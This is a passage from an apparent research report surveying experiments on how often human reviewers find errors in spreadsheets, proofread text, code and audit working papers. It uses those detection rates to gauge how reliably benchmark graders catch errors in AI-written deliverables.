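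The kinds of error auditors found suggest which kinds they missed. Only 6 of the 483 errors in the 50 workbooks (about 1%) were wrong inputs, because the auditors had no source documents to check inputs against. In the collection of published failures, 19 of 121 (about 16%) were data-entry errors. Published failures are a skewed sample, but one would expect a gap that wide if auditors mostly can't see wrong inputs. Omissions, counted only where a formula relied on a blank cell, made up less than 3% of the errors in the 50 workbooks. When Panko and Halverson had people build a spreadsheet in a laboratory and knew what it should contain, 31% of the errors were omissions.

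Inspectors working without the author also raise false alarms. In the study of 25 workbooks, about 70% of the issues they raised proved to be poor practice or no error once the author had explained them. An inspector who can't ask the author must either report many false alarms or let some real errors go.

Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, add that the Dartmouth auditors may have worked too fast. Software inspectors start missing many more errors when they read more than about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour, and the auditors' 3.25 hours also had to cover the software tests and the record-keeping. Whether this criticism holds depends on whether copied formulas are counted. At that rate, the median workbook's 105 to 193 distinct formulas would take between half an hour and two hours, which fits in the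 time available, but its 1,294 formulas including copies would take at least six and a half hours. Aurigemma and Panko also object that nobody checked what share of the errors the procedure found, and this objection is harder to answer.

Inspectors can estimate what share of a workbook's errors they find without knowing the true count. Two or more people inspect the same workbook independently and compare lists, a method Aurigemma and Panko recommend for future work. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first inspector found 10 of the second's 15, or 67%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the errors, the workbook has about 30, and the two inspectors together found 25 of them. Errors that are hard for everyone to find will be missing from both lists, so the estimated detection rate is likely to be too high. Powell and colleagues had the data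 for this estimate in their study of 25 workbooks, since two researchers inspected each one independently, but the paper gives only the combined results.

### How long commercial reviewers take

Firms that check financial models professionally spend far longer on reviews than the Dartmouth auditors did. Most of the figures below are practitioners' own estimates, which Aurigemma and Panko collected, and nobody timed the reviews for research.

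| Review | Time |
|---|---|
| GDPval grader, first grading of a task | 109 minutes on average, for at least two deliverables |
| Dartmouth auditors | 3.25 hours on average per workbook |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers, Amsterdam | 25 to 75 hours for a workbook of moderate size |
| Model reviewers in the City of London | 25 to several hundred hours |
| Aurigemma and Panko's account of commercial inspection | About 50 hours per person, with three to five people |
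| US Army Corps of Engineers, planning models | A few hundred hours |

The Army Corps began requiring these reviews after opponents in legal disputes inspected its models and found errors. Its review teams include subject specialists and software specialists. Aurigemma and Panko's figure works out to 150 to 250 hours of work per workbook. Even the shortest PricewaterhouseCoopers review, which covered one workbook, took about 14 times as long as the average GDPval grading.

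The comparison is a little unfair to graders because the files are so different. Croll (2003), in *A Typical Model Audit Approach*, says the workbooks that City reviewers receive have from 1,000 to 10,000 or more distinct formulas. At 100 to 200 formulas an hour, one person would need 5 to 100 hours to read them once, which explains much of the commercial times. The median Enron file, with 14 distinct formulas, would take less than ten minutes. A GDPval grader therefore has time to read every formula in a small workbook. Reading a workbook like the median one in the Dartmouth sample would take half an hour to two hours, which could use up that deliverable's whole share of the 109 minutes and leave no time to check the inputs against the reference files.

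## Spreadsheet experiments that count missed errors

The auditors who inspected working spreadsheets could not say what share of the errors they had found. Researchers can measure that share in experiments, usually by planting the errors. Panko puts the average detection rate at 60% over nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, but that average combines very different rates for different kinds of error. Most participants in the experiments below were students working on small files.

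### How the experiments worked

Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh led two early experiments on finding spreadsheet errors. Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993), in *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to look for up to two planted errors in each of six small spreadsheets. The participants found only about 55% of the errors, which the researchers call simple and conspicuous. Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, gave 113 MBA students a one-page spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and the students found about half.

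In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Panko also planted eight errors in a spreadsheet. Sixty undergraduates, whom Panko tried to keep from rushing, first inspected it alone and found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

Warren Anderson extended Galletta's one-page spreadsheet and planted 15 errors in it for a 2004 master's thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, which Aurigemma and Panko summarise. His 65 participants had used spreadsheets for 6.8 years on average, and they worked in a simulated version of Excel so that he could collect data. They found 37% of the errors, the lowest rate in any of these experiments, and none of them found all 15.

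Howe and Simkin (2006) used a larger file, a construction company's workbook with sheets for payroll, office expenses and a five-year projection. Their 228 students found 67% of 43 planted errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) tested 13 professionals, eight of them accountants, and 34 accounting and finance students on a nearly identical workbook with 42 planted errors. Participants had to correct each error in the file. The professionals had no time limit, took 28 minutes on average and corrected 72%. The students worked in a 60-minute class, took 36 minutes on average and corrected 58%.

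Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors instead. In an earlier experiment, students had built a two-year projected income statement for a maker of microwave slow cookers from a written description. The exercise had only one correct answer, so the researchers could count the errors without relying on an earlier reviewer to find them. They counted 97 errors in 44 of these workbooks. Other students each inspected one workbook, with a warning that it might have no errors, one or several. They found 54 of the 97 errors, or 56%. The paper mentions no time limit. It gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another, but only 44 fits one workbook per person.

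| Experiment | Participants | File | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | 30 accountants, 30 MBA students | Six small spreadsheets | Up to 12, planted | About 55% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1996 | 113 MBA students | One page | 8, planted | About 50% |
| Panko, 1999 | 60 undergraduates | One spreadsheet | 8, planted | 63% alone, 83% in threes |
| Anderson, 2004 | 65 experienced users | One page with added parts | 15, planted | 37% |
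| Howe and Simkin, 2006 | 228 students | Three sheets | 43, planted | 67% |
| Bishop and McDaid, 2008 | 13 professionals, 34 students | Three sheets | 42, planted | 72% and 58% (corrected) |
| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | 44 or 33 undergraduates | One student-built workbook each | 97, natural | 56% |

### Which errors people miss

In Anderson's results, the rate varied greatly from error to error. He also ran 11 auditing programs on the same spreadsheet and scored each one on whether it drew attention to each error. The table lists ten of his 15 errors.

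| Planted error | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Variable omitted | 58% | 18% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| "25" typed instead of "C25" | 55% | 36% |
| Range is incomplete | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Error in a lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
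| Year-2000 date error | 2% | 36% |

Most of the errors at the top of the table look wrong to anyone who reads the formula carefully, but more than four in ten people missed each of them. A number stored as text looks like any other number on screen. Two other errors involved COUNTIF, an Excel function that counts the cells meeting a condition. Participants found one 51% of the time and the other 8% of the time, so unfamiliarity with the function can't explain the difference.

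Bishop and McDaid sorted their errors in the same way as Howe and Simkin, which allows a comparison.

| Kind of error (number in Bishop and McDaid's workbook) | Professionals | Students | Howe and Simkin's students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a misspelling (4) | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Breach of a company rule (4) | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Data entry, such as a negative amount (8) | 68% | 63% | 72% |
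| Formula (26) | 79% | 63% | 54% |

Whether reviewers find clerical errors depends heavily on what they think they are looking for. Howe and Simkin told their students that there might be spelling errors, and the students found two thirds of them. Bishop and McDaid's participants showed little interest in such errors, and most of the professionals thought them irrelevant. Excluding clerical errors, the professionals in that study corrected about 77% of errors and the students about 63%. GDPval graders rank deliverables without being told to list errors, so they too may overlook errors that seem irrelevant to the ranking.

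The 85% for company rules is probably a best case, because participants had the rules on a page of instructions. One rule was that only employees with codes B or C could receive overtime pay. A GDPval grader would first have to find the rule in a reference file. Reviewers may miss an error even when the correct information is in front of them. One formula compared spending with a limit of 7,000, although notes in the workbook gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, and none corrected it on the second visit. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic easily and so didn't examine the number. An accountant who knows how to spread equipment costs could overlook the charity's laptops for the same reason.

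In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas and about 0% for errors in the overall model, such as omissions and misunderstood requirements. The estimate for slips looks too high. Aurigemma and Panko's students found 69% of slips, and Anderson's participants found one typing error 55% of the time and another 32% of the time. Panko gives no counts for the estimate of zero, but it is plausible, since reading every cell doesn't show a reviewer what is missing. Most people did find Anderson's omitted variable, but when a formula leaves out a variable, the variable's own cell is probably still on the sheet, whereas a cost that the author forgot entirely doesn't appear anywhere.

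Suppose a reviewer of the charity's budget has a 52% chance of noticing that the salary range is too short, the detection rate for Anderson's incomplete range, and a 48% chance of noticing the wrong travel method. The second figure is the rate at which Aurigemma and Panko's students found planning errors, in which the author had the wrong idea before typing anything. If the two chances are independent, the reviewer finds both errors about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who misses either one will not see that the budget is over the board's limit. The fabricated average in the memo has no close equivalent in these experiments.

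### Planted errors and natural ones

Aurigemma and Panko used natural errors because software engineers had found it very difficult to plant realistic ones. People who plant errors tend to choose faults that are easy to define, and they may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. Errors that people make without noticing are also hard to produce on purpose. In software testing, planted errors have given good estimates of how many easy errors remain in a program, but poor estimates of how many hard ones remain. A careful experimenter would therefore match planted errors to natural ones in frequency and visibility, and Aurigemma and Panko say Anderson did not do this.

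The mix of error types matters because some types are much harder to find than others. Panko describes two experiments in which people built spreadsheets from written instructions. In one, 23% of the errors were mechanical (roughly, slips), 45% were logic errors and 31% were omissions. In the other, where the spreadsheet was about building walls, the shares were 3%, 44% and 53%. The wall instructions gave the crew size, the length of the working day and the number of days in two short sentences, and participants often left one of these out. Bishop and McDaid's classification has no category for omissions.

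By Panko's rough rates, reviewers find 92% of slips, 50% of logic errors and no omissions. They would then find about 44% of all errors in the mix with 31% omissions and about 25% in the mix from the wall task, both well below the 60% average.

Students in Aurigemma and Panko's 2014 study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, found 56% of the natural errors in a spreadsheet exercise, while participants in eight experiments with planted errors found 63%. But the natural errors came from a short classroom exercise, and the people who made them had much the same training as the people who looked for them. A consultant's model would also have errors that depend on knowledge of the client's business, and an outside reviewer could find those harder to spot. None of the errors came from an AI system, so AI errors could be easier or harder to find than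 either kind.

The rates within that experiment are uncertain too. The students found 11 of 16 slips and 39 of 81 planning errors, but with so few slips, the difference in rates could be due to chance. These counts also include only 50 of the 54 errors the students found. The researchers say they could not classify the other four, although the 16 slips and 81 planning errors already add up to 97.

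### Experience, time and visible formulas

Galletta and colleagues found in 1993 that accountants were better than other participants at finding accounting errors. Experienced spreadsheet users were faster than novices but no better at finding formula errors. Participants with both kinds of expertise found the most errors in the shortest time.

Bishop and McDaid's professionals outperformed the students by 16 percentage points on formula errors and 20 on rule violations, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers think their results may differ from those of Galletta and colleagues because that study had participants rate their own spreadsheet expertise. But Bishop and McDaid had only 13 professionals, and Anderson's experienced users did worse than any of the student groups. Teo and Lee-Partridge (2001), in *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice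 on spreadsheet error detection*, found that detection seemed to depend on the type of error, how prominent it was and whether participants had practised finding errors before.

The professionals' 72% is the closest of these figures to a rate for expert graders, but a grader in a test like GDPval would probably do worse. Bishop and McDaid asked people to find errors in one small workbook, with the rules on a page beside it. A GDPval grader has to rank at least two deliverables and often has reference files to read. The grader may know the field better than Bishop and McDaid's professionals needed to, which would help in finding errors of method. Even under the easier conditions, the professionals left about nine of the 38 non-clerical errors in the workbook.

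The evidence on time is indirect. In Galletta and colleagues' 1996 experiment, students who read the spreadsheet on paper found more errors than students who read it on screen, but also took longer, so either the paper or the extra time could have helped. If detection follows the exponential law from search theory, professionals who find 72% of the errors in 28 minutes (k = 22 minutes) would find 93% in an hour.

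The same 1996 experiment tested whether seeing formulas helps. Students who had only the final numbers did about as well as students who could also refer to the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. This did not help them find errors either, though it seemed to reduce false alarms. The result may be specific to small files, since a reader can recalculate a one-page spreadsheet from its numbers but not one with a thousand formulas. Still, a grader who opens the workbook instead of a PDF copy is not necessarily more likely to notice a wrong formula.

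### Looking at a cell and missing the error

Bishop and McDaid recorded which cells each participant selected and for how long, using a tool embedded in the workbook. They counted a cell as inspected if the participant edited it or selected it for more than 0.3 seconds. Participants who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the share of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation between participants.

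Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *Spreadsheet End-User Behaviour Analysis*, used the same recordings to map where people looked. Totals and bottom-line figures got more attention than other formulas. In a row of copied formulas, participants checked the first cell and mostly skipped the rest. This saves time if every cell is a copy, but one payroll row in this workbook has formulas for the first four years and the typed number 235,600 for the fifth.

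The researchers then built a button that highlights every cell the user has not yet inspected, and tested it on 16 software students. The eight who had the button inspected 90% of the cells, and the eight without it inspected 64%. But the students with the button corrected 62% of all errors, compared with 59% for those without it, and both groups corrected 63% of the formula errors. The groups were so small that the difference in errors corrected could easily be chance, and a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Careful people may also both inspect more cells and find more errors, in which case making everyone click on more cells won't make them careful. The 93% estimate for an hour is doubtful because more time may not help reviewers who have already looked at a wrong formula and accepted it.

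Another formula had two errors. It took a figure from the wrong cell on another sheet, and it multiplied that figure by four, although the correct cell already held a yearly amount. Of the 13 professionals, five corrected the formula completely. Six noticed a problem but repaired it incorrectly, and four of those six fixed the reference but left the multiplication. Bishop and McDaid suggest that participants did not consider that one cell might have more than one error. The researchers counted only correct repairs, so their rates are somewhat lower than the rates at which people noticed a problem.

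### Groups of three and overconfidence

Panko's participants found 63% of the errors working alone and 83% after pooling their lists in groups of three. No group found an error that none of its members had already found alone, and one group lost an error that a member had found. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) reports that the gains came from the errors individuals found hardest. Bishop and McDaid simulated this pooling by combining the results of every possible trio of their students, and the average trio would have corrected 81% of the errors. If people missed errors independently, trios would have reached about 95% in Panko's experiment and 93% in Bishop and McDaid's, so the members of a trio must often miss the same errors.

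In GDPval, three graders judge each sample without sharing the errors they notice. If only one of them sees the short salary range, the other two vote without knowing about it.

In the same 1999 experiment, Panko found that people inspecting alone were overconfident. He later suggested that people know about the errors they have fixed but don't know how many remain, so each correction makes them feel more thorough. In an unpublished study that Panko describes, developers often said they didn't see how their spreadsheet could contain an error after spending "so much time" testing it. When the interviewers asked if this meant 20% to 40% of their working time, a typical reply was that spending that much would be crazy. An overconfident reviewer is likely to stop too early, as in Lijo's model, where workers who underestimate the error rate check too little.

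### Automatic flags

Nixon and O'Hara (2001) used a version of a real company's workbook with 17 planted errors to test several programs that flag suspicious cells. The best program caught 84% of the errors. The worst caught 27%, but it was built for cell-by-cell inspection, and they used only its automatic parts. Nixon planted the errors himself and, for most of the programs, also judged whether a flag was good enough, which may have inflated the scores.

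In Anderson's experiment, the programs found an average of 27% of the errors, while people found 37%. The programs caught the number stored as text five times as often as people did, but never caught the typing error in the data. Based on Anderson's figures, a reviewer who used one average program, acted on every correct flag and otherwise found errors at the usual rate would find about 54% of the errors, if the reviewer and the program missed errors independently.

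The flags were almost useless for finding natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five advanced students run Excel's error checker and Spreadsheet Professional, which the Dartmouth auditors also used, on the workbooks with the 97 errors. The students knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether the software had flagged them, with instructions to give it the benefit of the doubt. Out of 970 chances for a useful flag (97 errors, five students and two programs), they recorded five, or 0.5%, all by the same student. At most five of the 97 errors, or about 5%, had a flag that any student considered useful.

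The researchers' main explanation is that 84% of the errors were planning errors. A formula that carries out the wrong plan can be regular, like the charity's travel calculation, so a program has nothing to flag. Software also can't detect omissions because, as Panko points out, someone who forgets one of ten cost items doesn't leave a blank row for it. Flags can also do harm if people trust them. Panko cites a study in which students with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than students without one, because they accepted bad suggestions.

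These results are hard to reconcile with the audits by Powell, Baker and Lawson, in which software found about 82% of the errors. More than half of those errors were found with maps of each sheet, a feature Aurigemma and Panko did not test. Aurigemma and Panko also used student exercises, while the audited workbooks came from real organisations and may have had more errors of the kind that software can find. The auditors' quick inspections may also have missed many planning errors, as Aurigemma and Panko suspect, which would exaggerate the software's share. If the auditors found only 56% of the errors, as Aurigemma and Panko's students did, and the software flagged none of the rest, it would have found about 46% of all the errors, or about 21% without the maps. Even 21% is far more than 0.5%, so missed errors can explain only part of the difference.

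## Detection rates in proofreading, code inspection and audit review

The 60% average in the spreadsheet experiments comes mostly from students checking one small file. A deliverable may also include a report and slides, so detection rates for other kinds of documents matter too. In *Thinking is Bad*, Panko argues that people who check spreadsheets, text and program code run into the same limits of human thinking, and that similar rates in all three fields are a reason to trust each of them. The averages do agree fairly well, but people are much worse at finding errors that show only when they compare two sentences or documents than errors visible in a single word.

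### Misspellings, wrong words and wrong meanings

According to Panko, proofreaders find about 85% to 95% of misspellings that don't form a word, such as "ther" for "there". They find only about 70% when the mistake is another word, such as "love" for "live", and a far smaller share of grammatical errors. Proofreaders also miss more errors in long words than in short ones, and Panko found the same pattern with long and short spreadsheet formulas. He takes the proofreading rates from other research and doesn't give the design or size of the experiments.

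In Shafto's *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (2015), 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 proofread four passages of about 350 words, with seven minutes for each. Every passage had 24 planted errors: eight in spelling, eight in grammar and eight in meaning. The meaning errors were wrong words ("moon" for "sun") or pairs of swapped words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". In two of the passages, bold italics marked the errors and participants only had to correct them. In the other two, participants had to find the errors first, and they corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors.

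The younger group corrected 66% of all errors and the older group 53%. The two groups did about equally well on spelling, so the gap came from errors in grammar and meaning. Shafto counted only the errors that participants corrected, so they probably noticed somewhat more than these percentages. That may be why her spelling rate is below Panko's range.

Of the three kinds, meaning errors are the most like wrong facts in a report, but they are easier to find than many wrong facts. A reader can spot "moon" for "sun" from the rest of the sentence. The fabricated $81,000 in the charity's memo fits its sentence, as most other amounts would. The 39% detection rate is therefore probably too high for fabricated figures that the reader doesn't look up. A reader who compares the figure with a source could do better.

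The passages also had an error about every 15 words, so participants must soon have realised that there were plenty to find. They read slowly, taking seven minutes for 350 words, or 50 words a minute. At that pace, a 10,000-word report would take three hours and 20 minutes, and a GDPval grader who split 109 minutes evenly between two deliverables could read about 2,700 words of each, with no time left for the reference files.

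Some errors in reports are contradictions, such as a summary that gives one total and a table thirty pages later that gives another. Shafto describes an earlier experiment by Zabrucky and colleagues in which older readers noticed conflicts with general knowledge as well as younger readers did, but were worse at noticing that a text contradicted itself, especially when the conflicting statements were not next to each other. The experiment compared age groups, so it gives no detection rate for working professionals, but it suggests that contradictions take more attention to find when the statements are far apart.

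In 1983, Levy found that proofreaders with limited time detected more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. *Proofreading familiar text* describes follow-up experiments that removed a possible flaw in Levy's design, and people again found errors faster and more accurately in familiar text. The participants were reading text that somebody else wrote. Authors checking their own prose could still do worse, since they know what they meant to write. A grader didn't write the deliverable, so a second reading should help if there is time for one.

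### Errors that remain in published text

Bick, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Man or machine*, studied natural errors in text that newspapers had published, most likely after spellchecking or proofreading it. Two employees of the Danish Language Council, which sets the official spelling rules, and a university researcher each marked errors in about 200,000 words from seven Danish newspapers, half from 1999 and half from 2019. A program called DanProof also checked the text. The researchers then discussed every marked item and used the official dictionary to settle disagreements, which left 520 errors in the older text and 230 in the newer.

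| Who checked | Share of errors found, 1999 text | Share of errors found, 2019 text |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreader A | 46% | 41% |
| Proofreader B | 48% | 36% |
| Proofreader C | 57% | 44% |
| At least one of the three | 84% | 76% |
| DanProof | 73% | 72% |

These rates are upper estimates, since the count leaves out any error that everyone overlooked. Only 18% of the errors in the older text and 15% in the newer were marked by all three proofreaders. The figures for "at least one of the three" are calculated from the share of errors that only DanProof found. They are close to the 88% and 79% expected if the three had missed errors independently, so the second and third proofreaders added a lot. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, by contrast, the members of a trio often missed the same errors.

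The proofreaders raised few false alarms. At most about 12% of any proofreader's marks were on correct text, compared with 36% of DanProof's flags in the 2019 articles and 90% of flags from the spreadsheet program that the Dartmouth auditors used.

The newspapers had already removed many of the easy errors, which probably explains why language professionals did worse here than ordinary adults did on Shafto's planted misspellings. The 2019 text fits this explanation, since it had fewer than half as many errors as the earlier text and each proofreader found a smaller share of them. Most of the improvement was in spelling, so a larger share of the remaining errors were grammatical.

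If AI deliverables follow the same pattern, a better model will make fewer errors, but reviewers will find a smaller share of them. Lijo's model of checking assumes that errors stay equally easy to find as the drafter improves. If the better model's errors took twice as long to find, the share of drafts that still contained an error after checking would double, from 0.85% to 1.7% in his example. Danish spelling is very different from financial analysis, so the pattern is only a reason to doubt his assumption.

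### How software teams inspect code

Software companies have had to deal with the same problem for decades. A program may contain a wrong statement that looks fine to the person who wrote it, and one reader won't reliably notice. Fagan published a method for inspecting code in 1976, and most later methods follow it. Panko and Aurigemma and Panko describe how it works:

1. The author explains to a team what the program has to do, how it is organised and what particular sections are for.
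2. The team members prepare for up to about two hours.
3. They meet for up to about two hours and go through the code. A session covers only about 100 statements, because longer inspections find a smaller share of the errors. (Panko's earlier paper allows 200 lines.)
4. They record the results, which lets the company measure how well its inspections work.

Software engineers working alone find about 40% to 60% of the errors, according to Aurigemma and Panko, and fewer if they rush or inspect for too long. One round of team inspection under Fagan's conditions usually finds 60% to 80%. These ranges summarize other research, and the two papers don't describe the individual studies, so the ranges are better for rough comparison than for calculation.

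Because a single round of inspection misses many errors, companies repeat it as they combine parts of the program. They typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on inspection and on testing, which means running the program and comparing the results with known correct ones. The share of faulty lines falls from between 2% and 5% to between 0.1% and 0.2% by the time they ship the program. If each round of inspection found 70% of the remaining errors, inspection alone would need about three rounds to do that, reducing a rate of 3.5% to about 0.09%.

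Testing finds some of the errors in code, but a report can't be run. Aurigemma and Panko point out that even for a complex spreadsheet, building a second one may be the only way to get correct results for comparison. Many programming errors also become obvious, for instance when the program crashes, whereas a wrong figure in a workbook or board paper causes no visible failure.

Fagan's method is slow compared with grading. A team of three that used the full four hours would spend 12 person-hours on 100 statements. Panko estimates that testing and inspection need roughly a third of all project time to reach reasonable detection rates. GDPval's graders spent 27% of the time the task itself took, but if they split it evenly between two deliverables, each got less than 14%.

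Panko also warns inspectors against checking only the difficult parts. A long formula is more likely to be wrong than a short one, but there are usually many more short ones. Suppose a workbook has 20 long formulas, of which 10% are wrong, and 400 short ones, of which 2% are wrong. The long formulas contain two errors and the short ones eight. A reviewer who checks only the long formulas will miss at least eight of the ten errors.

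### Checking another auditor's working papers

Auditors record their tests of a client's accounts in working papers, and more senior colleagues check these before the firm signs its opinion. Managers spend more than half of their time on this review, according to Bamber and Ramsay, in *Workpaper Reviews*. To study it, researchers plant errors in a set of papers and ask auditors to review them. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (2010) reports that reviewers in earlier research "only rarely" found more than 50% of the planted errors.

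The lowest rate comes from an experiment with inexperienced reviewers and documents much like a multi-file deliverable. In Carrasco (2016), *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, 67 master's students in accountancy, who averaged about seven weeks of audit experience, reviewed a fictional junior auditor's work on a company's investments. They received partly audited financial statements, the procedures the junior was supposed to follow, a schedule of the investments, memos and supporting documents.

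The papers had eight planted errors. Five were mechanical mistakes in carrying out or recording the work, such as a missing signature or an adjustment with the debit and credit reversed. Three were conceptual mistakes in applying accounting or auditing rules. In one of these, the junior had checked what the client paid for an investment but signed off on its value at the end of the year.

On average, the students found one of the eight errors, or about 12%. Carrasco scored them generously, counting an error as found if the student asked for more work on the item or wanted to discuss it with someone. The rate was low partly because she chose an area of auditing the students barely knew, so that earlier experience wouldn't affect the results. But inexperience probably isn't the whole explanation, since Aurigemma and Panko's undergraduates found 56% of the errors in a small workbook. The audit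 students also had to compare documents, and most of the errors couldn't be seen on a single page. The experiment can't separate the effect of inexperience from the effect of having to compare documents.

The study also tested whether the setting matters. Some students worked in the same room as a woman playing an audit manager. Carrasco told them that she was working on something else and would not review their work. They still found more errors, averaging 1.30 of the eight, compared with 0.76 for students who worked alone. Even the best group, who had also prepared similar papers themselves just before, found only 1.57.

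Auditors of different ranks tend to be better at finding different kinds of errors. Harding and Trotman's *Hierarchical Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1999) found that seniors, who are a step above staff auditors, were more accurate on conceptual errors but less accurate on mechanical ones. When Harding and Trotman combined the findings of people who had worked separately, a senior and a staff auditor did better than two seniors or two staff auditors. Ramsay had found similar differences between managers and seniors in 1994. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch's *Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (2002) found the same differences between managers and seniors whose firms had organised them by industry.

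If other professions work the same way, an expert with long experience may be good at noticing that the charity's travel budget uses the wrong method but poor at noticing that the salary range is one row short. This fits Bishop and McDaid's finding that professionals did worse than students at spotting the typed limit of 7,000. Three graders with similar careers could then miss the same slips, and adding a junior colleague might help more than adding another expert. Just giving each rank its own kind of error to look for doesn't bring the same benefit. Professional advice has recommended this, but Bamber and Ramsay found that it doesn't make reviews more efficient.

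Auditors also overestimate how reliable reviews are. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) reports that staff and senior auditors were similarly overconfident in their judgments about errors. *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?* (Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski, 2008) reports that partners, the most senior people in a firm, overestimated how many planted errors their subordinates would find. Their predictions were no more accurate for important errors than for unimportant ones. People who rely on expert graders to catch errors in AI work could easily overestimate them too.

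Reviewers may also look harder when they have a reason to care about the person whose work they are checking. In an experiment from the working paper *Coaching Today's Auditors*, reported in Going Concern's *Research*, 136 practising audit seniors reviewed a colleague's search for a client's unrecorded debts. The researchers varied whether the colleague worked in the same country and how likely the two were to work together again. Seniors who used their comments to teach the colleague also found more of the planted errors. The link may not be causal, because conscientious reviewers probably do both. A grader comparing two unlabeled deliverables would lack this reason to look harder, because there is nobody to teach.

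Time pressure matters outside the laboratory too. *Audit Engagement Review* uses errors in published audit reports, including typing errors, as a sign of weak review. These errors were more common when auditors were short of time and less common for more important clients. Companies whose audit reports had such errors were also more likely to have misstatements in their accounts, so careless prose gives readers some reason to distrust the numbers. It is riskier to trust the numbers because the prose is clean. If an AI system writes clean prose around wrong figures, a reviewer who does this will check too little.

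### What each task shares with a multi-file deliverable

| Task | Who checked | Material and time | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading, planted errors | 48 adults | 350 words in 7 minutes | Spelling 76%, grammar 63%, meaning 39% (corrected) |
| Proofreading, natural errors in published text | 3 language professionals | About 200,000 words | 36% to 57% each |
| Code inspection, alone | Software engineers | About 100 to 200 statements in up to two hours | 40% to 60% |
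| Code inspection, one team round | Team that knows the code and its purpose | About 100 statements, with up to two hours each to prepare and meet | 60% to 80% |
| Audit review, earlier experiments | Auditors | Working papers | Rarely over 50% |
| Audit review, investments | 67 accountancy master's students | One set of related documents | About 12% |

Proofreading resembles reviewing an AI-written report in that the reader goes through continuous prose without knowing which sentences are wrong. But a proofreader can find nearly every error from the text alone and doesn't have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Detection rates for spelling errors are a poor guide to how well reviewers find errors in AI work. The 39% rate for errors of meaning is more useful, as a rough upper limit on how often readers catch wrong statements without checking a source.

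In code, as in a workbook, one line uses the result of another and a wrong line can look normal. Code inspectors have help that a grader lacks, because the author explains the program to them and they discuss a small amount of code with colleagues. A grader has the original request, which is the best protection against omissions, but has to work out alone how the deliverable meets it.

Audit review is the closest match to GDPval grading. The reviewer checks somebody else's professional work, in several documents that refer to each other, against rules that are partly in other files and partly things the reviewer has to know. But the reviewers in these experiments judged only one set of papers and had to write down problems, and in Carrasco's experiment they also had a list of the procedures that the work should have included. GDPval graders have to rank at least two deliverables, usually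 without such a list. They are also much more experienced than Carrasco's students, so their detection rate is probably higher than the 12% in her experiment, but it may be lower than the 50% that practising auditors seldom exceeded.

None of the experiments in the table used slides. A slide has little text to proofread, and its charts may not show the underlying numbers. To check such a chart, a reviewer has to open the workbook and find the source cells, which is closer to the audit students' task than to proofreading.

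## Attention research on missed second errors and unexpected errors

Bishop and McDaid planted two errors in one formula, and four of their 13 professionals fixed one and left the other. Since the 1960s, radiologists have worried about a similar problem, in which a doctor finds one abnormality in an X-ray and misses another. Psychologists have since studied such misses with simpler pictures, as well as why people overlook things they aren't looking for and why they miss a larger share of things that rarely appear. Nearly all of this research uses images, so its miss rates don't apply directly to a spreadsheet or a report.

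### Satisfaction of search

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can miss a second. Tuddenham described this problem in 1962 and Smith in 1967. They thought the radiologist felt satisfied that the first abnormality explained the image and stopped looking, which is why radiologists call the effect satisfaction of search. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), it may account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology.

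About 30 years passed before anyone tested the idea. Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made copies that were identical except for an added simulated lung nodule. In several of the group's experiments, radiologists found the real abnormality less often in the copies, so the nodule was the likely cause.

Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010), in *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, ran ten experiments with untrained people and non-medical images. Participants looked for the letter T among L-like shapes, and were more likely to miss a faint T after finding a dark one. Medical training therefore can't be the whole cause of these misses. Many psychologists now call the effect "subsequent search misses", because that name doesn't imply that anyone felt satisfied.

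Adamo, Cox and colleagues ran a later experiment of this type in *How to correctly put the "subsequent" in subsequent search miss errors* (2019). Thirty students looked at displays of 25 small shapes, of which one or two were Ts, and had up to 15 seconds to click on every T. When a display had two Ts, one was dark and the other faint. The students missed the faint T 36% of the time when it was the only one, and 55% of the time after they had found the dark one. Another 30 students searched displays in which every shape was black. They missed a T 21% of the time when it was the only one, and 45% of the time after they had found another.

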